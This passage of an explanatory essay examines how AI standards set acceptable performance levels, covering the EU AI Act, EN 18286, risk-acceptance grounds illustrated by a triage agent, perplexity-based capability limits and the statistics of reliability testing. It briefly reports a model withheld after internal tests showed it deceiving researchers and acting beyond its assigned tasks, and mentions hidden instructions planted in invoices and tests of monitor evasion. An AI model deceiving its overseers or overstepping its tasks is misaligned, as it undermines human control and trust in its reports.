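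The provider's freedom is limited because buyers can compare declared levels and a market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces product rules) can investigate a system on sale. But if the authority thought 80% was too low, it would have to show that the level was not "appropriate", much as a critic of a Paris Call signatory would.

The request does allow standards to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system, so a future standard for recruitment software could set a minimum accuracy level.

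The wording on robustness is even looser. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers can nearly always make a system slightly more resilient with more time or money. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. Article 15 puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, so the hidden instructions in the firm's invoices would belong there. A tester following the firm's purchase agreement could therefore mean something different by a "robustness test" than one following the Act.

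### Why the quality standard came first

A quality management system is the set of policies, procedures and records a company uses to make sure its products meet their requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one.

In May 2024, the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Joint Research Centre objected that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act is meant to protect the people whom AI affects. Naderi and colleagues found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with authorities.

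EN 18286 is more closely tied to the product. Its clauses on leadership, planning and support resemble those of ISO/IEC 42001, but its clauses on the product's life cycle follow the pattern of the medical device standard ISO 13485 and apply to each AI system that the quality system covers. The provider must write requirements for the system, verify and validate it, keep technical documentation, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. An auditor could therefore ask for the file on the applicant-ranking system itself. Naderi and colleagues also note that EN 18286 is not a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms.

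Several things probably helped it to finish first. The committee could work from existing standards. The Joint Research Centre had recommended quality standards from product-safety law as a reference, and much of ISO/IEC 42001 was reusable. The committee also did not have to agree on any numbers. Experts on hiring software and experts on medical imaging can accept that a provider must set acceptance criteria, even if they would never agree on the same criteria.

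There was also a case for finishing EN 18286 last. It covers the quality system, which brings together a provider's procedures for risk, data, logging and other matters, and the standards for those procedures are still drafts. A provider that adopts EN 18286 now may have to rewrite parts of its system as each of those standards is published.

The invoice agent's supplier could also adopt EN 18286, but it would benefit less because the standard defines quality in terms of meeting regulatory requirements, and the Act sets few of these for systems that are not high-risk. Naderi and colleagues reviewed the standard clause by clause and estimated that an assessor could apply about 47% of it to such a supplier as written. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16% would lose its content. They warn that a certificate of "quality" is nearly meaningless unless the supplier clearly declares which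 requirements it is using in place of regulatory ones.

### Product law and management certificates

Accreditation bodies use different standards for different kinds of certifier. ISO/IEC 17065 is for those that certify products, processes and services, ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for those that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17024 is for those that certify people. JTC 21, the European AI committee, has started with standards for people and organisations. Luxembourg's July 2026 list of the committee's major published standards includes EN 18274, on the competence of AI ethicists, and EN 18286, but no European standard that sets performance limits for an AI system.

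The AI Act combines these categories. It regulates a high-risk system as a product, with a CE marking like the one on a toy, but many of its duties concern how the provider runs its organisation. Some systems, including certain biometric ones, must be assessed by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires this body to examine both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation.

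Accreditation for one of these tasks is weak evidence of competence in the other, because they need different skills. An auditor of management systems may never have judged whether a set of test CVs represents real applicants, and an engineer in a testing laboratory may never have audited a complaints procedure.

Certificates can have the same mismatch. If a certification body audits a provider against EN 18286 under the rules for management systems, the certificate applies to the provider, even though many of the standard's clauses concern individual AI systems. A buyer who sees the certificate in an advertisement for the ranking system may well think the system itself was certified.

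The 2026 regulation partly addresses the problem by introducing codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess. Some codes correspond to products under other safety laws, some to biometric systems, and some to the underlying AI technology. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The codes should help match assessors to systems, but they don't set the product requirements that the assessors are supposed to apply.

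Missing standards also affect who does the assessment. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality system, so applying it alone is not enough. Once standards cover all the requirements for the AI system, more manufacturers will be able to do without an outside assessor, and it will matter more whether those standards include requirements that a weak product would fail.

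### Are process standards worth having?

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) defend general standards that focus on process. They argue that no performance threshold could be meaningful across all sectors, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify methods, duties and the form of the evidence, while separate "profiles" set the thresholds for each sector. A profile for software that helps doctors decide whom to treat first might set a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of patients with a condition that the software identifies.

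Process requirements also suit products that change often, because a test result applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. A requirement to retest after every significant change applies to all later versions too. Records also help accident investigators establish which version was running and what the provider knew about it.

Some consumer representatives agree. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, helped write EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) argues that the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards by turning legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify.

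Verifying a process can still reveal little about the product, as the lax supplier's certificate shows. The strict supplier is also at a disadvantage, because a company that sets a demanding limit is more likely to miss it, and so to have a nonconformity on its record, than one that sets an easy limit. If buyers look only at certificates, suppliers have a reason to promise less. A process standard can also gain requirements without becoming more informative. The Joint Research Centre warned that a large number of requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they were abstract or open-ended. Small companies would presumably find them hardest to meet.

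Bisconti and Galisai's defence is convincing if the sector profiles are published, because the general standard and a profile would together form a complete requirement, with a number for an assessor to apply. Few current drafts could serve as such profiles. Those on computer vision and language processing cover particular technologies rather than sectors, and their titles refer to evaluation methods, which need not include pass levels. The 2026 regulation obliges the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, and these could set thresholds for medical or industrial AI.

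Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge the risk that, when the work is divided this way, the authority responsible for a sector and the one responsible for AI may each assume the other is handling a particular control. For example, a medical regulator might expect the AI standards to specify how often a diagnostic system may miss a tumour, while the people writing those standards expect the regulator to decide.

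## Who sets the level that counts as good enough, and on what grounds?

Even if the regulator and the committee decide which of them will set the limit on missed tumours, research can't establish what that limit should be. A trial might show that a system misses 4% of tumours, and doctors could estimate how many patients would die as a result. Whoever sets the limit must still judge whether that many deaths is acceptable, given that the system also finds other tumours earlier.

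A threshold combines a measurement with a judgement about how much harm to accept. For example, engineers can estimate how many more riders would survive if the limit on head acceleration in bicycle helmet tests were 250 g instead of 300 g, but helmets that met the lower limit would probably be thicker, hotter and more expensive, and some people would stop wearing them. Someone had to weigh these effects to set the limit, and technical expertise doesn't give anyone special authority to do that for cyclists. Committees of technical experts still make many such decisions.

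### The grounds in use

A regulator can cap the risk of harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry should impose on the public. The idea is that nobody should have to bear more risk than this, however much other people benefit. But applying a cap requires an estimate of the risk, which is harder to make for a new AI agent with almost no accident records than for chemical plants, which have decades of them. A fixed limit also gives a company no reason to reduce the risk further once it meets the limit.

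British law expects companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase got its meaning from a 1949 case about a miner who died in a rock fall. Under the court's test, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test keeps up with technology because a precaution becomes compulsory once it is cheap enough. Its weak point is the word "grossly", because two competent assessors can agree on every cost and still disagree about whether the company has done enough.

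Another option is to compare a new system with the one it replaces. French railway engineers use the rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". People already live with the old system, and its failure rate is usually known. If the old system was bad, though, the new one can be just as bad and still pass. American medical device law lets many products onto the market because they are comparable to a device already on sale. That device may have reached the market the same way, so a long chain of comparisons can lead back to a device that nobody tested properly in patients.

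For self-driving cars, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a human baseline, the "careful and competent" driver. This is stricter than a comparison with actual traffic, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets such a driver's reaction times at 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. People accept this baseline because it is what they expect of one another. However, machines and people fail differently. Unlike a thousand clerks, whose mistakes vary, a thousand copies of an agent can all accept the same forged invoice on the same morning.

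The EU's AI Act sets the required level partly by the state of the art. Somebody has already shown that this level is achievable, and it rises without anyone having to revise the standard. But if the best agents on the market follow 2% of hidden instructions, then 2% is the state of the art, even if that rate is too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

The provider can also choose a level and disclose it, as in the recruitment example. This works well when the buyer understands that level and suffers the consequences of a bad choice. It works less well for job applicants, who didn't choose the software and may never see its instructions for use.

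### One triage agent, several verdicts

Suppose a health service wants an AI agent to answer its urgent-care line, which takes 100,000 calls a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) About 2,000 of the callers have an emergency. The call handlers now follow a fixed script and miss 12% of these emergencies, or 240 people. Experienced triage nurses would miss only 5%, or 100, but the service can't recruit enough of them. The agent would miss 8%, or 160. About one missed emergency in twenty ends in death or permanent injury.

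The agent easily passes when compared with the script but fails when compared with a competent nurse. Both verdicts are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on what happens if the service rejects the agent. If the service keeps the script, 80 more people a year go home with an emergency that the agent would have spotted. If a refusal would finally persuade the government to pay for nurses, the stricter baseline saves more lives. The easier baseline also has a long-term drawback, because once the agent is in place it becomes the old system, and the next product only has to beat 8%.

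The "reasonably practicable" test gives a more useful answer than a plain yes or no. Suppose that for €200,000 a year, nurses could review the calls the agent is least certain about and catch 50 of the 160 misses. That would prevent two or three deaths or permanent injuries a year, at about €80,000 each. Few people would call that cost grossly disproportionate, so the agent fails without the review but might pass with it.

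| Ground | Who in effect sets the level | Verdict on the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of 6 serious harms per 100,000 calls | The regulator | Fail, with 8 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The health service, then a court if someone sues | Fail, because the nurse review is affordable |
| At least as safe as the script | Whoever wrote and ran the script | Pass, with 160 misses against 240 |
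| At least as good as a competent nurse | Whoever picks the nurses for the comparison | Fail, with 160 misses against 100 |
| State of the art, if rival agents miss 8% to 10% | The supplier's competitors | Pass |
| Declared level of at most 10% | The supplier | Pass |

The 8% figure also gives every missed emergency the same weight. An agent that misses 8% of emergencies, where nearly all the missed cases are broken wrists, is safer than one that misses 5% but tells stroke patients to go to bed. Standards can account for this by allowing fewer failures where the outcome would be worse. Aircraft regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, although whether testing could ever demonstrate such a low rate is a separate problem. Industrial safety standards grade their requirements similarly, using safety integrity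 levels.

An agent answers immediately at any hour, so more people may call. If calls rose to 300,000 with the same share of emergencies, the agent would miss 480 people a year, twice as many as the script does now, although each caller would be safer than before. This could still be a good result if the extra callers would otherwise have stayed at home with chest pain, but it is probably a bad one if they would have gone straight to hospital. A limit on missed emergencies per call doesn't distinguish these cases, and a limit on the yearly total might force the service to turn people away.

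Mistakes that someone can reverse deserve a looser limit. A healthy caller whom the agent sends to hospital loses an afternoon. A missed stroke does permanent damage, unless somebody notices in time. If the agent sent every caller a message an hour later, and this caught half of the missed emergencies early enough to treat, the effective miss rate would fall to 4% without any change to the model. (Nurses could send messages too, of course.)

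An average can also hide a group that the agent serves badly. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 emergencies involve callers who speak little of the country's main language. The agent misses 70 of these emergencies (35%) and 90 of the other 1,800 (5%), which gives the same total of 160. If the script misses 12% in each group, switching to the agent would cut misses among fluent speakers from 216 to 90 but raise them from 24 to 70 among the rest. The French rule would allow this because of the word "overall".

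A separate limit for each group would expose the problem, which the service could fix here by sending the 200 to its few nurses. Misses would then fall to 10 in that group and 100 in total, as good as having nurses on every call. But the standard's writers have to identify the right groups in advance, and a small group provides fewer cases to test.

### Thresholds for harms that have not happened

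With the most capable models, developers and regulators worry most about harms that would be enormous and have no track record, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They can't estimate a yearly rate for these harms as the health service can, so most of their thresholds concern what a model can do.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the signatories with the most capable models to write their own acceptance criteria. For the main large-scale risks, each company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also justify why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

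Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, the provider in effect chooses the level but has to defend it to the Commission's AI Office. The code is more specific about who inside the company is responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that providers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

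Several developers had thresholds of this kind before the code existed. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give meaningful help to a person with only basic training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. An assessor has wide discretion in deciding what help is "meaningful". The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the least careful company could end up lowering the level for the others.

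In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's own threshold on chemical and biological weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it applied the stricter protections. This is a decision rule in the checklist's sense, and a cautious one because it treats uncertainty as a reason for more protection.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

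OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be a major improvement, so a company's own threshold can evidently stop a release. But without knowing the test and the pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether the model failed narrowly, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the same threshold or a lower one. A company with a lower threshold could have released GPT-6.1 Astra and would have had no failure to announce.

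### The proposal to limit perplexity

Two months later, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a metric that all developers could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, The Rundown AI reported.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. A tester then gives it text that it hasn't seen and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

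log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the right token a 37% probability would score 0.99, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.69.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore wants "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's tools for checking a model's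 written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They also say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

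Perplexity has advantages as the property a standard measures. It is a single number that anyone with the model and the text can compute, and it keeps changing after models have answered every question in a benchmark correctly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

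The proposal is still a long way from a standard. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which seems too harsh for a first proposal. But the proposal would also let developers cross the limit once monitoring was good enough. It doesn't set that level, and nobody has agreed how to measure the quality of monitoring.

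Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In a similar earlier statement with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, they wanted the limits to be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. It is hard to see how voters would choose between 0.70 and 0.68 when the person proposing the scale can't say what either value would lead to.

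Comparing models from different companies is easier. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters instead removes the difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

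### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it covers only pretraining. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

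Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

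A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability, but not its maximum. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is powerful, but a model with a higher loss may be powerful too, so a company could not prove its model safe by complying with the limit.

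OpenAI's history supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI in that period, when most of its progress came from later stages of training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to fit a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the uncertainty range for the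 remaining share is 35% to 75%.

It isn't clear that this result applies to the leading closed models, or that it would hold under a cap. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might raise the figure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that Kaplan worries about this incentive because reinforcement learning has its own difficulties with alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). But gains from later training might stop without better pretrained models to build on.

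A perplexity limit would also be unusually easy to cheat. Most product tests require high performance, which takes work to achieve or fake, but a company would pass this one if its model predicted text badly. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens in ordinary text, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

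The limit would not stop research either. Companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large model, and progress could jump when the limit was relaxed or someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that these weaknesses make it incomplete rather than harmful, and that developers could add to a modest standard once they had one. They analyse a simple version with an obvious starting point, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity than today's for at least a few months.

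That is a good argument for using perplexity to slow development, but a weaker one for using it to measure danger, because even a perfect measure of capability would leave out behaviour. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests, and two models can predict text equally well even if only one deceives its developers.

Computing power, an older proxy for danger, has a similar problem. A 2025 California law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. Better algorithms had allowed these models to improve without crossing the threshold.

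Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to determine. The evaluation group METR examined the speed-up at Anthropic and found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, as reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out the company's plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor key metrics. These evaluators could check a limit on research speed-up,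 but if Anthropic kept redacting their evidence, everyone else would have to trust their result without being able to check it.

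## How many tests would show that an AI system is reliable enough?

A laboratory needs a surprising amount of testing to show that a system meets a strict reliability level. Suppose the firm requires its invoice agent to send fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments to the wrong account, and the laboratory runs 1,000 invoices without seeing a mistake. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that gets exactly 1 payment in 1,000 wrong would also make no mistakes in about 37% of such tests.

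### The zero-failure rule

An agent that fails each test with probability *p* passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, it passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The laboratory wants an agent right at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

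For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 tests without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the required number of tests is roughly 3/*p*. A limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

An agent that passes all 2,995 tests has shown a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 "with 95% confidence". This means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass them all at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance that the agent is good enough. If a supplier submitted twenty different agents, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

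### Allowing a failure or two

The zero-failure rule can reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the firm requires, would fail at least once in 2,995 tests about a quarter of the time. The laboratory can allow a failure or two, but it then needs more tests to keep the risk of wrongly passing an agent at 5%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 fails | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 fails |
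|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 78% | 26% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 69% | 8% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 61% | 3% |

Statisticians call the chance of passing a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. The decision rule divides the risk of error between the firm, as consumer, and the supplier, as producer. In the table, the firm's risk is the same in every row, and the supplier can reduce its own by paying for more tests. An agent that is only twice as good as the limit will usually fail under any of these rules, so a sensible supplier builds a much better one or pays for far more testing.

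The standard also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the agent fails once in 2,995 tests and the supplier persuades the laboratory to run another 1,747, all of which the agent passes. With one failure in 4,742 tests, the agent appears to meet the second row's requirement. But the option of extra tests gives an agent at the limit a second opportunity to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

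### One failure in a billion hours

By the same rule, a laboratory would need about three billion failure-free hours to confirm the aircraft regulators' limit, far more than anyone could run. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, describes a similar case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a confident estimate.

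Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. The curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

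Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli add that proving independence at the level aviation needs would take about as many tests as proving the whole system reliable. A firm that has three AI models check each invoice should also doubt that their failures are independent, because models trained on similar text may well miss the same forgery.

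Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. Many AI agents are closer to this case than flight controls are, since a laboratory can run thousands of copies without waiting for a physical process such as a landing. But someone also has to decide whether each result was correct, which can take far longer than the test.

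Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a period of safe operation should change engineers' existing confidence in a system. Strigini recalled in an exchange with Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the hours a commercial aircraft flies before certification add almost nothing to that confidence. This is because past success supports only modest predictions. An engineer who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a thousand hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures.

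Standards writers have long known about this difficulty. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### What driverless cars have shown

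Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they were safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

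The figures depend on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. The figures also depend on the size of the fleet, and Jones calls the assumption of 100 cars silly. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock say are needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has in effect already released them, and everyone else on those roads shares the risk during the test.

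Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now done something like this on a smaller scale. Its cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles and been in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

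Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but that would be enough only with no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's comparison is also narrower than Kalra and Paddock's, which covers all American roads. It leaves out freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates get hardly any snow. These are the company's own figures, but it takes its crash counts from reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

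Waymo also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because separating them would leave too few for each version. The combined record is therefore strong evidence about the company's cars over several years but weaker evidence about a version installed last week. Waymo assesses each new release separately before putting it on the road.

### Testing on the wrong mix

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ is only correct if each test is an independent draw from the situations the system will encounter, the grader judges every result correctly, and the system stays the same throughout. AI testing often violates several of these conditions at once.

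A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and situations it meets in real use. Suppose the agent misdirects 1% of payments on handwritten invoices and 0.01% of all others. If 2% of the laboratory's test invoices are handwritten, the agent's overall failure rate is about 0.03%, and it has a good chance of passing a test with a limit of 0.1%. But the firm buys from small builders, who write 20% of their invoices by hand, so the agent's failure rate there will be about 0.21%, more than twice the limit. Running more tests with the same mix would make the laboratory more confident in the 0.03% figure, which is wrong for this firm.

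There may be no stable mix of fraud attempts for a test to copy, because fraudsters send more of whatever works. A failure rate for attacks therefore applies only to a particular set of attacks, such as the pool in the firm's requirement. Agents that work through many steps are also harder to test, because an early mistake can lead to situations that no tester planned for.

### Near-duplicates and repeated runs

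Good test invoices take time to write, so a laboratory might write 300 and have a program produce ten variants of each with different names and amounts. An agent that misreads one variant will probably misread some of the others. Suppose it fails on 60 of the 3,000, or 2%. If the tests were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 3,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

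and the laboratory could report a failure rate of 1.5% to 2.5%.

Statisticians correct for clustering by multiplying the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of variants in each group, and ρ measures how similar results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten variants and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 tests carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √5.5, to about 1.2 points, and the range becomes 0.8% to 3.2%. If the standard requires the whole range to lie below 3%, the agent passes only if clustering is ignored.

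Clustering also weakens the evidence from a run with no failures. If all ten variants always pass or fail together, 3,000 tests without a failure count as only 300, so they show a failure rate below 1%, not below 0.1%.

Because many models are partly random, a laboratory may give the agent each invoice several times. Running 50 invoices 1,000 times each produces 50,000 results, which show very precisely how the agent handles those 50 invoices but little about how it would handle a new one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes one way to account for this, using statistical models that treat all the runs of one prompt as a group instead of counting each as a separate test.

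### Graders that make mistakes

People would need weeks to read 3,000 agent logs carefully, so laboratories often use another AI model as the judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, 2,995 apparent passes show only that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 500. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of correct payments, it will report about 15 failures for a perfect agent. These false alarms are the smaller problem, because a person can check 15 logs in a day, while missed failures are hard to find among thousands of passes.

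One correction is to have people grade a sample of the logs and use their verdicts to adjust the judge's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents open-source software for this, but cites evidence that the method performs poorly when people have graded very few examples. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tests, a random sample of 200 logs will probably contain no failures, so the laboratory can't use it to estimate how many the judge misses. The laboratory would do better to plant some known failures and count how many the judge catches.

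The judge's errors can also cluster. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models each verdict as depending partly on earlier verdicts in the same batch. In 100 new batches, the model's 95% prediction ranges covered 34 of the 36 patterns checked. A laboratory that grades its invoices once, in a fixed order, might therefore get a different failure rate from one that shuffles them and averages several rounds.

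### A system that changes during the count

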